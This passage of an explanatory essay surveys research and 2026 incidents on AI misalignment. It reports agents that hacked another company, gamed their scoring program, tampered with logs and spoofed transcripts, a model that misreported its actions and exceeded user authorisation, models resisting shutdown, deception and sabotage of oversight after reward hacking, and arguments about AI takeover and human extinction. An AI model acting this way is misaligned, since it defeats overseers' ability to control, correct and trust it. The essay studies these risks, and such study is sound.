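Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect is uneven across test questions. They also found signs that a model's internal activity before the harmful training partly predicts where the effect will appear. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues found that training on data from real people caused broad malice only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. They also studied models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, which is closer to what could happen by accident. Those models showed no broad malice, but they deceived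 more and sabotaged oversight more. This behavior is more worrying than the talk of bank robbery, because developers could easily miss it.

### What models prefer

Those experiments deliberately spoiled a model, so they don't show what an ordinary one wants, or whether it wants anything. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as getting a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a spread σ(*x*), and chose these numbers to fit the model's answers as well as possible with the formula

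*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)] )

where Φ uses the bell curve to turn a number into a probability. For example, if *x* has an average of 1, *y* has an average of 0 and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose *x* about 76% of the time.

A model with firm but unconnected preferences about each pair of outcomes wouldn't fit this formula. It would often prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*. Any three outcomes allow eight patterns of preference, two of them circular like this, so it would happen in a quarter of all triples. In the largest models, it happened in fewer than 1%. Larger models also fitted the formula better, and their preferences were more similar to one another's.

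Some of the preferences were unpleasant. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More capable models tended to be more opposed to gaining power by force, which is reassuring. Worryingly, they also tended to be more opposed to having their own values changed.

Other researchers doubt that these preferences amount to a coherent set of values. If you prefer saving ten whales to building a library, you should also prefer saving twenty. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this idea on 16 set-ups of various models. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with the same 30 alternatives. On average, only 59.5% of the resulting series had no reversals, in which a model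 chose a better version less often than a worse one.

Greater capability didn't clearly help. GPT-5.4 scored 41%, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 54%. Reasoning first helped more, raising the scores to 59% and 74%. The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere in seven steps counts as a failure, and the models' choices mostly moved in the right direction. When models saw two versions of the same outcome side by side, they picked the better one about 97% of the time, but their other choices didn't reliably reflect that ability.

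*Mind the Gap* (2026) warns that a model's stated preferences may also differ from what it does. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made 20 models carry out whichever task they chose. More capable models again showed circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) less often when choosing between questions, which supports Mazeika and colleagues' finding. The models avoided tedious work and questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. They preferred abstract reflection to nearly every kind of question that real people ask, and scientific and technical jobs to jobs in real estate.

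Several of these preferences have no obvious source in training. Companies would presumably want their AIs to be happy to alphabetise lists, and nobody is known to have trained them to dislike real estate. The researchers couldn't test versions of the models from before their later training, so they can't say where the preferences came from. Still, the preferences look a little like the jumble of unintended ones that Yudkowsky and Soares predict. They are mild, and a reluctance to sell houses isn't dangerous, but they show that training can give a model preferences its developers never chose.

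### Agreeing with each other and agreeing with us

Different models' rankings are more alike than they would be if each AI's values were an independent random draw. The typical correlation between two models' rankings was 0.79 in the experiment with questions and around 0.5 to 0.6 in the one with jobs. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that models agree because they learn from much the same text. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) likewise finds that the values of successive GPT models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5, have converged on an increasingly compact core, though later training can redirect a model's values.

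AIs can agree with one another without agreeing with people, so it is more useful to compare their judgments with human ones. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) does this using dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Making a model ten times larger brought it only about 21% closer to people's preferences. If that rate continued, a model would have to be about a thousand times larger to halve the distance (0.79³ ≈ 0.49). *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared three sizes of model in each of three families and found no systematic link between size and willingness to endorse limits on people's rights.

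Convergence also makes mistakes harder to contain. Suppose ten AIs each have a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw in their values. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all ten have one is 1 in 10 billion, so at least one AI will almost certainly be sound and can help catch the others. If they share the same values, the chance that all ten are flawed is 10%.

### Does reward breed power-seeking?

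The theorems about power-seeking apply to agents with random goals, so they can't show whether training a real model makes it more inclined to seek power. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, a model whose developers published checkpoints from many stages of its training. They gave 16 of these checkpoints the same 76 scenarios, which tested for behaviors such as evading shutdown, self-replication and deceiving people. A second model judged the responses.

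| Stage of training | Responses judged power-seeking |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning which answers are preferable | 38.2% |
| Early in reinforcement learning (step 200) | 46.1% |
| At the end of reinforcement learning | 11.8% |

The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, as in mathematics and coding. The last figure was not the highest, as it should have been if rewarding a model for success always made it more inclined to seek power. In a version with about four times as many parameters, the share of power-seeking responses also fell, from 35.5% at the first stage to 22.4% at the last, though it was higher than the smaller version's at both stages.

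There were only 76 scenarios, so the fall from 25% to 11.8% is a fall from 19 responses to 9. A second judge agreed with the first 69% of the time on average, but only 55% of the time at the peak, so the height of the peak is uncertain. Some scenarios almost invite scheming, and one asks the model to include steps that people might not notice. The model may also still have such thoughts but have learned not to express them. A model rewarded for getting a sum right gains nothing by acquiring resources. The study is therefore poor evidence about an AI that learns to run a business for a year at a time, though it does count against the idea that any successful training produces power-seeking.

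### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and 700 took part in the attack.

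Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. METR concluded that the main motive for the attack seemed to be understanding how the scoring program worked.

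In September, OpenAI shelved the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, and that OpenAI finds it hard to make a model push through obstacles while staying within its limits.

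Such behaviour has at least three possible explanations. The AI might have an alien final goal that has nothing to do with its task. People might have specified the task badly, so that the AI did roughly what they asked for. Or the AI might have weak restraint, meaning that it understood the limits but cared more about finishing the task.

Nothing in these accounts suggests an alien goal. The agents in July were trying to do well on a test people had set them, and Astra was trying to finish its users' work. Bad specification must partly explain what happened in July, since the agents spent so much effort on the scoring program. But no sensible reading of the test included breaking into another company, and agents that try to tamper with logs probably have some idea that people would object. At least one agent worked out what was happening, judged it malicious and refused to join in. Weak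 restraint therefore seems the best explanation of both cases.

This conclusion is tentative, partly because the agents' own words aren't entirely reliable. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts that METR examined were spoofed. The three explanations can also overlap. If training keeps rewarding high scores however a model gets them, the model may come to pursue high scores for their own sake, and a badly specified reward will have produced a divergent final goal. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

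Changing the instructions can help distinguish between the explanations. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by wording the request more strongly and explaining how to comply.

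An AI that valued its survival above everything else wouldn't accept shutdown just because the instructions were clearer, unless it was pretending. So o3 and GPT-5 mostly seem to have misunderstood what people wanted. Grok 4 almost completely stopped resisting only when told that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction, which looks more like weak restraint. Researchers could similarly rerun the hacking test with an explicit ban on touching outside systems. If agents obeyed the ban, the likely cause would be bad specification. If they broke it to raise their scores, the cause would be weak restraint. If they used their access for something unrelated to the test, alien goals would become a serious possibility.

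### Knowing, caring and future behaviour

Much of this evidence suggests that models can describe human values more fully than they act on them. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Huang and colleagues in which different models stated almost identical values, with less variation than among people, but often behaved differently. This is a mild form of the gap Yudkowsky and Soares imagined, in which a machine does well in an ethics exam but doesn't act on its answers.

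A model's understanding of human values still helps developers if, as Carlsmith suggested, it takes little to turn a concept the model already has into its goal. But the model also has the concept of a villain, and a badly designed reward can just as easily make it act like one.

Assuming that a superintelligence would behave like today's models is also risky. A model that can't take over the world never has to decide whether to do so, so its good behaviour is limited evidence. Thorstad argues that bad behaviour is weak evidence too, because no model that resisted shutdown in the experiment was about to cause serious harm, and an AI in that position might act differently. Values can also change a great deal during training. The share of power-seeking responses from OLMo-3 fell by nearly three-quarters between step 200 and the end of training, and developers will probably train a superintelligence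 for longer and on very different tasks.

Further research could move the estimate in either direction:

| Question | Harmful divergence is more likely if | It is less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| What does longer training do? | Models that learn long, real-world tasks deceive people and exceed their authority more often | Those tendencies fade, as power-seeking responses did in OLMo-3 |
| Do clear limits work? | Models break rules that they plainly understand | Models keep to clear rules, even in unfamiliar situations |
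| What do models converge on? | They agree more with one another but no more with people | More capable models quickly get closer to people's considered judgments |
| Does it matter who is watching? | Models behave worse when they think nobody will check | They behave the same way, and their internal activity shows no hidden aim |
| Do repairs last? | Malice returns after further training | A small amount of good training has a lasting effect |

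Passing a test is weaker evidence that an AI is well-meaning if a schemer would probably pass too. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that an AI is a schemer. It then passes a behavioural test that a well-meaning AI would pass 99% of the time and a schemer, which knows how to look trustworthy, would pass 90% of the time. Your estimate should fall only to about 48%. If researchers could instead examine the AI's internals with a test that a schemer would pass only 20% of the time, and a well-meaning AI still 99%, a pass would lower your estimate to about 17%.

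## How large a difference in values is catastrophic, and by whose standard

Even if researchers could measure exactly how an AI's values differed from ours, they would still need to know whether the difference was dangerous. People live peacefully with neighbours who want different things, but a superintelligence could do much more than a neighbour to get what it wants, and it isn't obvious how much disagreement we could survive.

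### From green tea to disempowerment

An AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned on the usual definitions, because it has a goal we wouldn't want it to have. Thorstad uses this example in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* to show how little we learn from calling an AI misaligned. He describes two much stronger kinds of misalignment that could lead an AI to disempower humanity. In "catastrophic underweighting", the AI gives human disempowerment far less negative weight than it should. In "rapid swamping", it values some goal so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm of disempowering us.

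Suppose an AI scores the loss of human control at −1,000,000 and each extra cup of green tea at 0.001. If taking over the world would lead to another million cups, the AI would gain 1,000 points from the tea but lose 1,000,000 from the takeover, so it would leave us in charge. An AI that gave too little weight to the loss of human control might score it at only −100, and then a million cups would be enough to justify a takeover.

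Even if the AI scores a takeover at −1,000,000, the value of the tea can outweigh that. If a takeover would eventually lead to another trillion cups, the tea would be worth a billion points. So an AI could overvalue each cup by a tiny amount and still be dangerous, provided the value kept adding up with every cup. If no amount of tea could be worth more than 1,000 points in total, the tea would never be enough to justify a takeover.

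An AI with a limited desire for people to drink tea would also be easy to satisfy, since people could drink some. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues that unintended preferences are not intrinsically dangerous if they are easy to satisfy. They become dangerous when the AI's best way to satisfy them is to get around its developers' control.

Thorstad accepts that some misalignment will go unnoticed, but says that no known case of an AI learning the wrong goal involves nearly enough misalignment to cause a catastrophe. This is somewhat reassuring, but the agents in those cases had very little opportunity to do harm. The agent that hoarded keys couldn't have disempowered anyone, however much its goal differed from human values.

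### Near misses

Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts list of counterarguments, points out that people would probably still want somewhat different things after reflecting for as long as they liked. Human values therefore cover a range. If an AI's values fell within that range, you would have no more reason to fear a future shaped by the AI than one shaped by another person. Even one person might end up with different values depending on how her reflection went, such as the order in which she read the same books. A slightly misaligned AI might therefore want exactly what she would have wanted if she had reflected differently.

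A larger region surrounds this one, containing values that aren't ours but that incentives can keep in check. Most cruel people seldom do anything terrible, because it isn't in their interest. Grace expects this outer region to be smaller for advanced AIs, which would presumably be harder to punish. She concludes that we need to know whether we can align an AI closely enough, not just whether we can align it perfectly, and nobody knows how close is enough.

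Yudkowsky argues that value is fragile by imagining that one human value, such as our dislike of boredom, is removed entirely. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose doesn't look human. But a program that has learned from photographs hardly ever leaves out the nose, though a child drawing from memory might. Although one was made of neon green goo, nearly all the computer-generated faces she has seen look normal.

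The usual reply is that powerful optimisation magnifies small errors. Producing a typical face is much easier than finding the image that a face-recognition program scores highest, which may be a pattern nobody would take for a face. A superintelligence looking for its favourite future would be doing something more like finding that highest-scoring image. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that creatures lacking even one crucial human desire would probably cause a catastrophe once they could get exactly what they wanted without giving us a say.

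An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose each possible future is worth between 0 and 100 to us. The AI's scores are within 1 point of ours for nearly all of them, but one future in a billion is worth 0 to us and 200 to the AI. While the AI can choose among only a thousand futures, there is about a one in a million chance that it badly misjudges any of them. Once it can choose among a trillion, it badly misjudges about a thousand and picks one of those, even though its values haven't changed.

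If the AI's scores were never off by more than 1 point, its favourite future could be at most 2 points worse for us than our own favourite, however many futures it could choose from, because it might overrate its favourite by 1 and underrate ours by 1. So the largest error matters more than the average one. Grace is right that small errors are harmless if they are small everywhere. Training gives developers good evidence about errors in familiar situations, but much less about errors in futures nobody has seen.

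The danger also depends on how hard the AI searches. Suppose a tenth of all futures are worth more than 90 to us, and the AI settles for the first one it finds that scores above 90. The chance that it picks a badly misjudged future is about one in 100 million, even if it could bring about a trillion different futures. Grace notes that no physical system can be a perfect maximiser, because the calculations are intractable. She imagines a machine that tidies your house by following a huge number of simple rules and never looks for strange new ways to make it tidier. Employers often prefer workers who predictably follow the rules, so companies might want AIs like that. But companies also have a reason to want AIs that can work out how to meet an objective, since then nobody else has to do the planning.

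Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect an AI to end up with almost all human values. They think engineers skilled enough to give an AI every human value except a love of novelty could almost surely keep it from acting until they had finished. They worry more about an AI whose values only look close to ours.

They also accept that developers needn't write down every human value with the right weight, since an AI might be able to aim at whatever people are trying to achieve. They think this is possible in principle but far beyond current methods. They consider it even more important that the AI let people correct it. If it did, it could start out much further from our values without causing a catastrophe, because we would have time to notice and fix the problem.

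### Wanting power, but not that much

Two agents can conflict even if their goals are compatible. Grace's example is a person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree to make red cubes, but they would compete if there weren't enough energy for both projects.

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss four ways humanity might survive in a paper on "AI survival stories". Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If AI does become that powerful, its goals might keep it from destroying us, or we might be able to detect and disable any system whose goals would lead it to do so. They count humanity as destroyed if it dies out, shrinks drastically for thousands of years or loses control of its destiny.

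One argument for pessimism about AI goals is that AIs built to promote some people's interests will come into conflict with others. Svarc replies in *Defending Alignment* that conflict doesn't entail the destruction of humanity. Countries also favour some people over others, plan for the long term and get into conflicts, but we couldn't infer from this that a very powerful country would destroy humanity. We would want to know the mechanism, such as nuclear weapons in the hands of leaders who might use them.

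Like Thorstad, Svarc thinks an agent can want some power without always wanting more. To conclude that an AI that wants power would destroy humanity, we would need the stronger claim that, for a wide range of plausible goals, pursuing power is an AI's best chance of getting what it wants *all things considered*, even if this destroys humanity. An AI with many goals might also want to defer to people, avoid violence or respect certain procedures.

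Cappelen and colleagues agree that a country can seek power while giving some weight to the welfare of foreigners. But they argue that countries also leave each other alone because they fear retaliation, and that we might not be able to deter an AI vastly more powerful than us. They are also considering a period of thousands of years, over which they think countries might well cause a catastrophe too.

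They also suggest that the danger depends on how people treat AIs. If we keep destroying AIs and replacing them with better ones, taking what they produce and frustrating their goals, even a moderate desire for survival or power could become dangerous. They propose estimating three probabilities: that an AI seeks power and self-preservation, that people treat it very badly, and that the two together lead to catastrophe. If these were 50%, 20% and 30%, the chance of catastrophe by this route would be 3%. That would be enough for them, because they only want to show that our chances of avoiding catastrophe are a few percentage points lower. But it doesn't support the view Svarc attacks, that power-seeking normally ends in catastrophe.

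### A little kindness

People care a little about weaker creatures. We kill a great many animals, but we also rescue stranded whales and protect rare frogs when we gain little from it. If a superintelligence cared about us even that much, it might leave us alone, because it would give up very little by doing so. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. An AI that captured all the Sun's light and set aside a billionth of it for us would give us about twice as much as we get now.

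Caring slightly doesn't always lead an agent to give a small share, though. Let *w* be the weight the AI gives to people's welfare, with the rest of its concern going to other goals, and let *s* be the share of its resources that it gives us. The result depends on how extra resources add to the AI's score:

| What the AI values | Its score | What we get |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit of resources counts as much as the last | (1 − *w*)(1 − *s*) + *ws* | Nothing, if *w* is below 1/2 |
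| Each extra unit counts for less, whoever gets it | (1 − *w*) log(1 − *s*) + *w* log *s* | A share equal to *w* |
| For people, only survival counts, and it takes a share *c* | (1 − *w*)(1 − *s*), plus *w* if *s* is at least *c* | *c*, if *c* is less than about *w* |

If *w* is a billionth, the AI in the first row gives us nothing, because it always does slightly better by using the next unit for something else. The AI in the second row gives us a billionth of everything. The AI in the third row spares us only if doing so takes few enough resources. Yudkowsky and Soares make the related point that giving an AI a few humanlike values isn't the same as giving it all our values with a low weight, so that they could influence what it does once its other desires were satisfied.

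Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI would care about us even this much. They suspect that the human tendency to care about all sorts of things we encounter is a quirk of ours, perhaps connected with peer pressure and our tribal past. Optimists reply that humans, the only highly intelligent species we know of, turned out at least slightly kind. Several accidents seem to have contributed, such as our need to trade favours and our habit of understanding others by putting ourselves in their place. Other minds may well have had different accidents that made them kind. AIs also learn from human writing, and developers reward them for treating people well.

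Pessimists can respond that evolution shaped our instincts mostly before we were clever, whereas developers will keep training an AI after it becomes clever. If kindness lowered its scores, more training might remove it. That is a reason to doubt that the AI would be kind, but it doesn't show that the chance of slight kindness is close to zero. To remove all kindness, developers would have to train the AI on tasks where even a trace of it was a handicap, and most tasks aren't like that.

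The *kind* of concern matters as well. Many people want to preserve nature, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a sufficiently advanced humanity would edit it, for instance by getting rid of parasites that eat other animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve us might want to edit us too. It might grant everyone's wishes without any safeguards, so that humanity lasted until the first person wished for its destruction. It might hold us to the moral views of the 2020s for ever, or decide that every animal counts equally as a person and build a paradise for nematodes. (They are the most numerous animals, so at least it would be popular.)

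Optimists think these examples make kindness look harder than it is. If you tried to help some aliens and they clearly hated it, you would stop, and if you weren't sure how to help, you could leave them alone. You wouldn't need a complete theory of what was good for them. The best response is that the aliens might welcome every small change you made and still end up as something they would once have found horrifying. A teenager with unlimited wishes could ruin her life in the same way, without anyone forcing her.

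Slight kindness is therefore a better answer to the claim that everyone would die than to the claim that the future would be catastrophic. If an AI kept us alive in a reserve, or gradually turned us into something it liked better, humanity would still have lost control of its fate. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* expects a takeover by misaligned AIs to kill a large fraction of humanity, but considers extinction unlikely. It adds that whether you expect 25% or 90% of people to die probably shouldn't change what you do very much, which seems right if you want to prevent the takeover either way.

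We might also survive if only some AIs care about us. Suppose each superintelligence has a 10% chance of doing so. If people build only one, we have a 10% chance of surviving. If they build many and the AIs divide up resources peacefully, the tenth that care about us could get about a tenth of everything, far more than we need. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a model like this, but warn that the AIs might fight instead, that the uncaring ones might find it easy to destroy us, and that the caring ones might be less capable. The model also assumes that the AIs' values vary independently, but AIs trained in similar ways tend to have similar preferences.

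### A future without us

Some people wouldn't consider even human extinction a disaster if the right successors took our place. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed us all, since we succeeded earlier species. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly accused Elon Musk of favouring his own species over digital life.

In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, also from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that people should build a superintelligence one day, but that rushing to build one now would produce a future terrible even by a cosmopolitan standard, which values strange and flourishing minds of every kind. The AI might not be conscious, and even if it were, it might not want to fill the universe with other flourishing minds. They think most possible minds don't value variety,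 so the first superintelligence would probably use its head start to stop any other kind of civilisation from existing. They call this something like a "cosmic paradox of tolerance", because people who love variety can't safely give all the power to a mind that doesn't.

Soares illustrates the worry with a parable in which an AI burns people and aliens for fuel and fills galaxy after galaxy with elaborate puppet shows, no two alike. Nobody is watching the shows, and the AI, which never had any feelings, long ago replaced itself with simpler machines.

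Someone who cares about the happiness of all minds equally might find this too pessimistic. A paperclip maximizer could, in principle, take pleasure in every clip it made. Consciousness may be common in complex minds. Octopuses and humans both seem to have it, although their last common ancestor was a very simple animal that lived more than 500 million years ago. AIs trained on human writing might also pick up our concern for other minds. And humans might not do better. If we controlled the galaxy, we might spend most of its resources on our own comfort and keep much of the rest as wilderness.

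These are good reasons not to assume that every future without humans would be empty, but they don't show that the happy machines would last. An AI that enjoyed its work might hand it over to more efficient machines that felt nothing, unless it valued enjoyment or needed enjoyment to do the work well. The claim that *most* AI goals lead to bleak futures also has a weakness, because it depends on how we count goals. By this standard, it is unclear whether a future run by AIs would be better or worse than one run by people. That uncertainty is a reason to wait, because people can decide later to create other kinds of minds but can't reverse their own extinction.

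Thorstad lists several reasons why someone might deny that a future without humanity would be catastrophic. Perhaps we don't make the world better by improving the lives of people who would otherwise never exist. Our descendants might suffer, or our replacements might be wiser and more numerous than us.

Human extinction could be bad because of the process of dying out, because of humanity's absence afterwards, or both. Killing eight billion people would be terrible because of the pain and the lives cut short, whether or not we care about later generations. Some philosophers think this is the only harm. On their view, it would not be bad if humanity ended because everyone freely chose not to have children.

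Others think the absence would be a further loss, and perhaps a much larger one. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought killing the last 1% would be a much greater loss than killing the first 99%, because it would also prevent everything people might have gone on to achieve. A few philosophers think the world would be better without us, but most of them still oppose killing anyone to bring that about.

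Now imagine that a superintelligence persuades everyone, by honest argument, to stop having children. People live comfortably, and the last of them dies peacefully 120 years later. Machines then spread through the galaxy, and trillions of them are conscious and happy. The table shows how four standards would judge this future, and how their verdicts would change if the AI killed everyone instead or if the machines felt nothing:

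| What matters | Peaceful end, happy machines | Everyone killed, happy machines | Peaceful end, unfeeling machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's survival and control of its fate | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Harm to people who exist | Not bad | Terrible | Not bad |
| That harm, and the loss of humanity's future | Very bad | Worse still | Very bad |
| The total happiness of all minds | Excellent | Excellent, despite the deaths | Very bad |

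The claim that unknown values make good and bad futures equally likely leads to conflicting probabilities under different standards of good. Suppose there are only three possibilities: people flourish, happy machines replace us, or nobody flourishes. If only human flourishing counts as good, even odds mean that its probability is 1/2. If happy machines count as good too, even odds mean that the first two possibilities have a *combined* probability of 1/2. Both can be true only if there is no chance that happy machines will replace us, and someone who claims to know nothing about an AI's values can't be sure of that.

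So the even odds can hold for one of these standards but not both, and we can't determine which standard to use from facts about the AI. Gallow's result about an agent's preference between two acts avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which outcomes are good. But to use it to estimate the chance of a *good* future, we have to define good. Some bad futures are less disputed. If an AI killed everyone and left the galaxy to machines that felt nothing, that future would be bad by all four standards in the table.
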